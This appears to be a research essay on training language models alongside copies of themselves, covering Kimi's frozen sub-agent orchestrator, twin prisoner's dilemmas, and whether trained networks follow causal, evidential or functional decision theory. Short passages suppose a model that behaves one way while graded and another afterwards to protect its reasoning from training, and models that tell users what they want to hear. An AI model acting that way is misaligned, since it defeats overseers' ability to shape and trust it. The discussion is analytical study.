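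Training the roles together can matter more than whether they share weights. In a path-planning task, Zhao and colleagues trained two agents separately, and the pair solved 16% of the problems. A pair trained together, with separate weights, solved 96%. Swapping their roles after training reduced this to 6%. Zeng and colleagues found less benefit from joint training. In two of their three workflows, including voting, a model trained alone and then placed in every role did at least as well as the jointly trained team.

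### An orchestrator with frozen helpers

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report on a model that predates the one in the twin experiment, describes a third arrangement. An orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. Training changes only the orchestrator, while the sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training.

Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. Credit is ambiguous, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each sub-agent did. Training everything together can also be unstable. Moonshot therefore treats the sub-agents' output as observations from the environment. To save computation, it starts with small sub-agents and later switches to larger ones.

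The orchestrator's reward is

$$\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because it might otherwise do all the work itself. The second rewards it for subtasks that the sub-agents finish, so it gains less by creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The last term is the quality of the final result. Both $\lambda$'s fall to zero during training. Zarov and colleagues likewise penalise an organisation that hires too few specialists.

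Moonshot also limits the time a task may take, counting only the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and its three sub-agents take 4, 6 and 10, the stage counts as 11 steps. Dividing the same work into parts of 6, 7 and 7 steps would reduce this to 8.

Freezing the sub-agents makes the copy term zero, because their weights do not change while the orchestrator learns. The individual gradient is therefore the correct gradient of the orchestrator's reward until the sub-agents' checkpoint is replaced. It includes the effects of the orchestrator's instructions, which affect the sub-agents' behavior without changing their weights.

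If the orchestrator played the twin game against a frozen copy and was rewarded only for its own points, it should learn to defect. But Moonshot rewards the result of the whole task, and the closest equivalent in the twin game is the pair's total. With that reward, the orchestrator should cooperate in the original game, because cooperating adds one point to the total whatever the frozen copy does.

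The +10 game is less reassuring. If the frozen copy cooperates 90% of the time, the gradient of the total is $9 - 16 \times 0.9 = -5.4$, so the orchestrator learns to always defect. The pair then averages 4.05 points per player, well above the 2.53 that the best shared policy earns when the copies sample their actions separately. If an engineer later gave the new weights to both players, both would defect and earn nothing. In practice, an orchestrator and its sub-agents read different prompts and can learn different behaviour for each role, so this danger is greatest when copies do the same job.

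### What companies disclose

Few companies explain how they assign rewards when they train models to work with copies of themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, found only one industrial system, Kimi K2.5, whose developer explicitly says it trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Kimi's user page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the design to a football team in which only the coach is trained.

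Much less is public about K2.6. Moonshot says the model can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps, but the survey treats this as information about how people can use it, not as evidence of how Moonshot trained it. The survey reports no comparable disclosures about other companies' orchestrators, so we can't tell from it whether their sub-agents learn from their own results, from the team's, or not at all.

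Reports about running many agents do not fill this gap. Zarov and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. That number does not show what reward the agents' model received in training. One reader of the Kimi note guessed that companies already train sub-agents on the team's reward. General Reasoning, which made Avalon-M1, does so, but according to Moonshot's report, its sub-agents do not learn while the orchestrator is being trained.

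## Does the trained network follow a decision theory, or only act as if it did?

Every update in the twin game relies on a counterfactual. The training program estimates how expected reward would change if one copy, or every copy, became slightly more likely to cooperate, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The network does not make this estimate. When it plays, it turns a prompt into an answer, and it may or may not consider alternatives as it does so.

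Training on summed rewards follows the full gradient and makes the one-weight policy cooperate almost every time, but the policy considers no counterfactuals. It computes only $1/(1+e^{-w})$ and has no representation of the copy, the payoffs or the option of defecting. Kimi K2.6 was already comparing mutual cooperation with mutual defection at the first step of its training, although its update rule followed the individual gradient. So the gradient that training follows does not determine whether a network considers policy-level counterfactuals.

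### Behaviour, reasoning and selection

On one view, a network follows a decision theory if it behaves as the theory recommends. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, doubts that an AI system will follow one theory everywhere, but holds that we can model it as following a theory in any domain where its actions are consistent with that theory. Suppose a network cooperates with copies of itself, defects against strangers and one-boxes with predictors, including ones it has never encountered. We can then predict what it will do by modelling it as an FDT agent, and the people who deploy it need that prediction.

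A distinction from moral philosophy supports this view. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill separates a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. Checkmate determines who has won at chess, but good players rely on rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. Likewise, a person could always act as utilitarianism requires without having heard of it. A network could meet FDT's criterion by following rules of thumb that don't involve copies.

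The opposing view is that a decision theory is a way of reasoning. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defines FDT by what its agents consider when they choose, and a trained habit of cooperating involves no such consideration. The difference matters in practice because two procedures that agree on familiar problems can disagree on new ones. If the payoffs change so that both copies do better by defecting, an FDT reasoner will defect, while a network with a fixed habit will keep cooperating.

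These views differ most when the evidence comes from a single game, as it does during training on the twin prisoner's dilemma. The difference shrinks as the behaviour covers a wider range of problems, because a habit of picking the friendly option is not a plausible explanation for correct choices in a thousand unfamiliar games.

Several readers of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* took a third view, that training selects among kinds of reasoning the model had already learned from human text. One compared fine-tuning to Bayesian updating, with the model shifting towards whichever existing tendencies would have produced the reinforced answers.

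We can see how this might work with a model that has three lines of reasoning. In 60% of its answers it argues that copies choose alike, and cooperates. In 30% it argues that defecting is better whatever the copy does, and defects. In the other 10% it argues that random sampling makes the copies' choices too loosely related, and also defects. With own rewards, cooperative answers earn 0.2 points on average and defecting answers earn 1.2, while the overall average is 0.6. Suppose each line of reasoning has an adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average policy-gradient step then changes each score by its probability times its advantage over the overall average:

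| Line of reasoning | Probability | Advantage | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies choose alike | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.24 |
| Defecting is always better | 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.18 |
| The copies are too loosely related | 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.06 |

The two arguments for defecting earn the same reward, but the one that was more common at the start grows faster. The reward determines which action the model learns to take, and the text the model learned from strongly influences which argument it gives for that action.

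If this is right, team rewards should make a model more sympathetic to FDT and EDT, because those theories provide the best-known arguments for cooperating with a copy. One reader of the Kimi note predicted this. Another replied that a model could just as easily learn to do whatever its developer would want or score highly. That heuristic would also produce cooperation under team rewards, but it would give different answers once the developer's wishes changed.

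### What the choice responds to

Causal graphs help to make the dispute precise. In the mechanised graphs that MacDermott and colleagues use, every ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which fixes how it depends on the things that influence it. The mechanism of a decision $D$ is the decision rule $\tilde D$. In the twin game, the twin's move $T$ has its own rule $\tilde T$. A CDT agent intervenes on $D$ and an EDT agent conditions on it, while an FDT agent intervenes on the rule and maximises

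$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde D = \tilde d)].$$

This formula differs from CDT's in two ways. It leaves out the agent's observations, which makes FDT updateless, and it assumes that an arrow runs from $\tilde D$ to $\tilde T$, so changing one's own rule changes the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues vary these two features separately and get six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
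|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| FDT that updates | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

(With transparent boxes, the player sees whether the million is there before choosing, and the predictor has filled the box if it expected the player to one-box on seeing it full.) An updateless CDT agent chooses a whole policy in advance but still defects against its twin, because changing the policy on its own machine does not change the policy on the twin's machine. To cooperate, it must also treat the twin's policy as following from its own.

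*A Causal Modeling Perspective on Decision Theory*, a paper from June 2026, complains that decision theorists tend to use such diagrams as informal aids. The paper proposes structural equations as a firmer basis, in which each variable is a function of its causes and some noise. Networks suit this treatment well. If $x$ and $x'$ are the two players' prompts and $u$ and $v$ are their random draws, their actions are

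$$a = f(\theta, x, u), \qquad b = f(\theta, x', v).$$

Setting $a$ by hand leaves $b$ unchanged, while altering $\theta$ changes both. An experimenter can also replace the second equation with a random device that cooperates just as often, which removes the dependence on $\theta$ and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. If a network still cooperates with the device, its cooperation did not depend on the link between the copies. Even on the behavioural view, a network counts as following FDT only if its choices change when that link is removed.

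The graphs also show a difficulty for an FDT agent, which needs to know what would happen if its code compiled differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain how an agent could find this out, even in principle. An engineer can measure the effect by perturbing the shared weights, but the network can't do this during a game, so it has to estimate the effect without testing it.

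We will probably never be able to tell from a network's behaviour whether it follows FDT or updateless EDT. MacDermott and colleagues find that the two seem to differ only on puzzles like the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect are badly defined, and they think updateless EDT is an adequate substitute for FDT when analysing machine learning systems. A contributor to DTBench wrote in the Kimi thread that they knew of no case where the two clearly differ.

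### Which learning rules favour updateless behaviour

Casper sorts learning rules by the rewards they credit to an action. Q-learning, actor-critic methods and the usual policy gradients credit an action only with the rewards that follow it. An agent that learns this way and sees the million in a transparent box will take both boxes, because its choice now affects only the extra thousand. Casper argues that a policy gradient that credited each action with the whole episode's reward, including any from before the action, would lead to updateless behaviour instead.

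Parfit's hitchhiker, which Casper treats as equivalent to the problem with transparent boxes, suggests that this is too simple. Suppose the traveller receives 10 points on being rescued and then decides whether to pay 1. From the decision onwards, paying brings −1 and refusing brings 0. Over the whole episode, paying brings 9 and refusing brings 10. Refusing is better by 1 point in both cases, so both rules teach the network to refuse. The traveller has already received the 10 points whenever it gets to choose, so crediting them adds the same constant to both choices. Episodes that end in the desert still produce no update.

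Casper also states a broader condition, that the learning rule should optimise the policy as a whole, and this one does give the updateless result. Evolution strategies meet it if the driver judges the same perturbed network that later acts in town.

To distinguish EDT from CDT, Casper looks at whether an agent learns only from what happened or also from what would have happened. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns only from its actual winnings finds that one-boxing earns more. An agent that also considers what the other choice would have earned from the same boxes always finds that two-boxing earns more. The one-boxing result depends on the predictor foreseeing the act itself. Bell and colleagues showed that if the predictor knows only the probability of each choice, value learners come to two-box even when they learn from actual winnings alone.

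A reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out that twins whose random draws always matched would not learn to behave as causal decision theory (CDT) advises. But they would learn to defect if the program also computed what each twin would have earned by switching its move while the other's stayed the same, and trained on that comparison. In that calculation, switching to defection always gains one point, even if neither twin ever defects alone during training.

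None of this requires the trained network to reason updatelessly. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes an artificial agent that thinks briefly, picks a policy for using the results of longer thought, and then follows it. The agent gives money to a predictor like the one in Dai's coin game because it chose the policy before it could work out how the coin would land. Demski calls this a "dirty trick" that offers no insight into updatelessness, because the designer has to time the choice to come after the agent's beliefs are sensible but before the critical information arrives. Training resembles this arrangement because the optimisation happens before the network reads any particular prompt, so the network may pay the driver without computing which commitment would have been best to make beforehand.

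### Equal weights and different prompts

FDT tells an agent to choose for every place where its decision procedure runs, so it needs a criterion for what counts as the same procedure. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two compute different functions if the foreign sign means "negative", and the same function in different notation if it means "positive", but nothing in the machines determines which it means.

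Suppose two copies of a language model play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. One copy's prompt labels cooperation A and defection B, and the other's swaps the labels. A model that chooses based on the payoffs may cooperate in both seats and so write different letters, while a model that simply tends to write A will cooperate in one seat and defect in the other. Whether the copies "do the same thing" depends on whether we compare letters or moves. Our reason for comparing moves comes from the game's payoffs, not from the network.

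In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises a related problem. Suppose FDT recommends one act in problem $P$ and another in problem $P'$. When an agent imagines FDT recommending something else in $P$, should it hold the recommendation in $P'$ fixed? If not, FDT may recommend an act in $P$ because of the benefits of a different act in $P'$.

A network with three weights makes the problem concrete. In the first seat its log-odds of cooperating, the input to the logistic function, are $w_1 + w_2$. In the second seat they are $w_1 + w_3$. The weight $w_1$ is common to both prompts and the others are specific to one. The network cooperates with the same probability $p$ in both seats, and we ask what would happen if it became slightly more cooperative in the first. There are several ways to make that change:

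| How the log-odds in seat one rise by $\delta$ | Change in seat two | Effect on player one's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $w_1$ by $\delta$ | $+\delta$ | $+p(1-p)\delta$ |
| Raise $w_2$ by $\delta$ | 0 | $-p(1-p)\delta$ |
| Raise $w_1$ and $w_2$ by $\delta/2$ each | $+\delta/2$ | 0 |

The last row is the smallest change in the weights that has the desired effect. The question "what if my output here were different?" therefore has at least three answers, one favouring cooperation, one favouring defection and one favouring neither, and equal weights do not determine which one is right.

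Training avoids the difficulty because it only computes how reward depends on each weight, and every weight has a definite effect. All three weights rise with summed rewards and fall with own rewards. FDT also requires choosing which differences to imagine, and neither the weights nor the training method determines that choice. The problem disappears if the prompts are identical, because $f(\theta, x)$ then gives the same probabilities in both seats however the weights change. But in real systems, an orchestrator and its helpers read very different prompts.

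### How sure an evidential reasoner must be

Before we can test for EDT, we have to know what it predicts, and against a copy that depends on how well the network knows itself. Suppose its belief about its own cooperation rate $p$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$. The chance that both copies cooperate is the average of $p^2$, which is $m^2 + v$. If the player cooperates, it should therefore expect the copy to cooperate with probability

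$$\frac{m^2 + v}{m} = m + \frac{v}{m}.$$

If it defects, the same reasoning gives $m - v/(1-m)$. The difference between them is

$$\rho = \frac{v}{m(1-m)},$$

which is the correlation between the two moves as the player sees it. As with correlated draws, cooperating is better by $2\rho - 1$. An EDT reasoner cooperates if $v$ is more than half of $m(1-m)$. With a mean of 0.5, the variance has to exceed 0.125.

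The earlier examples fall on either side of this threshold. A reasoner that thinks its rate is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with nothing in between, has a variance of 0.25. One that considers all rates equally likely has a variance of 1/12 (about 0.083). The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics that puts more weight near 0 and 1, has a variance of exactly 0.125, so EDT gives no recommendation.

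Evidence about its own past choices quickly removes an EDT reasoner's reason to cooperate. Statisticians usually describe beliefs about an unknown rate with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For these beliefs $\rho$ is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, so with these payoffs an EDT reasoner cooperates only if $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1. Each observation of an earlier choice adds 1 to one of the parameters, so a single observation is enough to make the reasoner defect, whichever beta distribution it started with. For example, a reasoner that starts at $\alpha = \beta = 0.3$ has $\rho = 0.625$ and cooperates. After it sees one record of how it answered the same prompt before, $\rho$ falls to about 0.38 and it defects, even if the record shows that it cooperated.

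It is unclear how much a language model knows about its own rate without such a record. The Kimi note invites readers to estimate how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors. The tickle defence, a related argument in philosophy, holds that an evidential reasoner who notices its own inclination learns nothing more from the act itself. Readers of the note disagreed over whether networks trained with PPO follow CDT or EDT with a tickle defence. Both predict defection in the twin game, so defection against a copy cannot distinguish between them. If the network cooperated but stopped when it read its own record, that would be evidence for EDT.

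### Tests after training

The table gives predictions for a network that understands the game, expects no later rounds and wants only points. The second column is for a causal reasoner that values other players' points as much as its own, since such an agent also cooperates with its clone, as Schwarz notes. The stranger reasons independently and cooperates as often as the network does. The predictor reads the network's probabilities before filling the opaque box. In the hitchhiker problem, the traveller knows it has really arrived in town.

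| Test | CDT | CDT, cares about others | EDT | FDT | Habit of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy, own rate unknown | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate if unsure enough | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| A copy, own rate known | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| A stranger | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| A copy trained further | Defect | Cooperate | Depends on the correlation left | Depends on what they still share | Cooperate |
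| A new predictor | Two-box | Two-box | One-box if unsure enough | One-box | Unclear |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Indifferent | Refuse | Pay | Unclear |

Training on team rewards produces cooperation with a copy, which fits four of the five columns. The most useful additional test is play against a stranger, since cooperating with a copy and defecting against a stranger rules out both a habit of cooperating and general goodwill. That pattern could also come from goodwill towards copies alone, but a network with that motive would still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

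Paying the driver is weaker evidence for FDT than it looks, because a model may have learned from human text that people should keep promises. MacAskill's Bomb case, which he offers as an objection to FDT, avoids this problem. In a version played for points, taking Right loses 1 point, and taking Left loses nothing unless a predictor has put a penalty there. The predictor puts a 1,000-point penalty in Left if it expects the player to take Right, and it errs once in 10,000 games. In this game it has put the penalty in Left and left a note saying so. CDT and EDT agents read the note and take Right. An FDT agent takes Left, because a policy of taking Left loses 0.1 points per game on average and a policy of taking Right loses 1. Neither kindness nor a promise would explain taking Left despite the note, so a network that did so with real points at stake would be hard to describe as following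 anything other than FDT.

The network might also be a causal decision theory (CDT) agent that has redesigned itself. A CDT agent that expects to meet copies and predictors would want to become an agent that cooperates with them, and people call the result son-of-CDT. According to a comment on *Can you control the past*, such an agent one-boxes only if the predictor examined it after the redesign, and two-boxes if the prediction came earlier. An experimenter could test for this by telling the network when the prediction was made. One reader of the Kimi note thought commercial incentives would favour this kind of agent.

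The row about a copy trained further needs a theory of partial similarity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) provides one. In their model, when a player deviates from a shared strategy, the other player makes the same change with probability $s$ and otherwise keeps the shared strategy. A strategy is in equilibrium if no such deviation raises the deviating player's expected payoff. At $s = 0$ this is a Nash equilibrium, and at $s = 1$ it is the best strategy for all copies to share. For small changes in the twin game, the player's gain from cooperating more is the individual gradient plus $s$ times the copy term, which equals $2s - 1$. Cooperation is therefore stable when the similarity is at least one half.

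Kundu and colleagues also tested nine language models on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, telling them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and taking ten samples at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine, including Kimi K2.6 without the twin-game training, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven of ten samples, and never above that level.

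Neither a fixed habit nor general goodwill can explain the six models whose choices followed the similarity score. In their written reasoning, the models rarely mentioned the welfare of both players but almost always mentioned their own payoff. Arguments from superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move, which leaves open what the other player does otherwise. With the twin game's payoffs, a model should cooperate above 50% similarity if it assumes the other player otherwise defects, and above 75% if it assumes the other player otherwise makes the opposite move.

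Other results from the same paper are harder to explain as reasoning about correlation. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated to some extent when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. The word "similarity" may prompt a familiar argument, which the model then follows without checking whether the number means anything. To test whether a model responds to the link itself, an experimenter would have to vary that link, for example by training the copy further, and let the model inspect it.

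### Would FDT itself advise defection?

A network that defects in training may not be a causal reasoner. One reader of the Kimi note, who generally prefers FDT, thought FDT "probably" recommends defection there, because training reinforces each answer according to how it compares with its group. Another reader said the model was playing a different, zero-sum game.

Whether this is right depends first on what the agent wants. Kimi's prompts give the points but don't mention the group. An FDT agent that wants those points should cooperate on the +2 prompts, because the program's later subtraction doesn't change how many points anyone receives.

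Suppose instead that the agent knows the scoring rule and wants a high *relative* grade. If all 16 answers in a group come from its own procedure, their relative grades average zero whatever the policy, so cooperating and defecting are equally good under FDT. This is weaker than the reader's claim, but FDT does recommend defecting as soon as some answers in the group come from other reasoning. The table shows the average relative grade of the FDT answers when they make up 90% of a large group.

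| The other 10% of answers | FDT answers cooperate | FDT answers defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | −0.1 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | +0.1 |

Defecting is better by 0.1 in both cases. A model whose reasoning varies from sample to sample, as Kimi's did, is in this situation. The same advice applies to an agent whose goal is to preserve its way of reasoning through training, because the program makes answers with negative relative grades less likely.

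So an FDT reasoner could defect throughout training and cooperate with copies once it was no longer graded against them. The final Kimi answer that the researchers print uses a dominance argument and does not mention relative grades, so it gives no sign of such reasoning. A reader suggested explaining the scoring rule to the model in the prompt and training it again. If an untrained model that usually cooperates started defecting after reading the rule, and switched back when told that only points counted, its defection would come from its goal and not from causal reasoning.

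### What frontier models say they prefer

When asked for an overall favourite decision theory, many of the strongest models name FDT. In the Kimi researchers' tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each did so in all 100 samples. Fable's answers often also expressed a more general preference for the family of theories popular on LessWrong. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT.

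This is puzzling if reinforcement learning pushes models towards CDT. Readers of the Kimi note offered several explanations. Someone who helped develop DTBench took it as evidence that AI companies do not yet do much multi-agent training of the relevant kind. Another reader thought that capable models adopt a character who holds such views, but that training on actual games would still push their behaviour towards CDT. A third suggested that the companies' training might favour FDT directly, by accident or on purpose.

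The most sceptical explanation is that the models give the answers that users seem to want. FDT is a niche subject, and people who bring it up usually favour it. On this account, a model contains many characters with different opinions, and the theory it names as its favourite shows which character the question elicited. Kimi's replies to the questions about LessWrong showed that its answers depend on such cues.

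However, flattery cannot fully explain Kimi's results. The open-ended question about its favourite theory contained the same cues before and after training, but CDT became a much more common answer, so something about playing the games changed the stated view.

A model's stated view of decision theory may still not predict well how it plays. GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both defected even when told that the other player was 100% similar. Both are smaller than the models that unanimously chose FDT, so their choices don't contradict those models' answers. No published result compares what a frontier model says about decision theory with how it plays against a copy, a stranger and a predictor. One reader of the Kimi note asked for a benchmark of how models behave in such problems. It would need to test which view the model states, both in friendly conversations and in ones where the user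 seems to dislike FDT, and how the same model plays for points in games that never mention decision theory.
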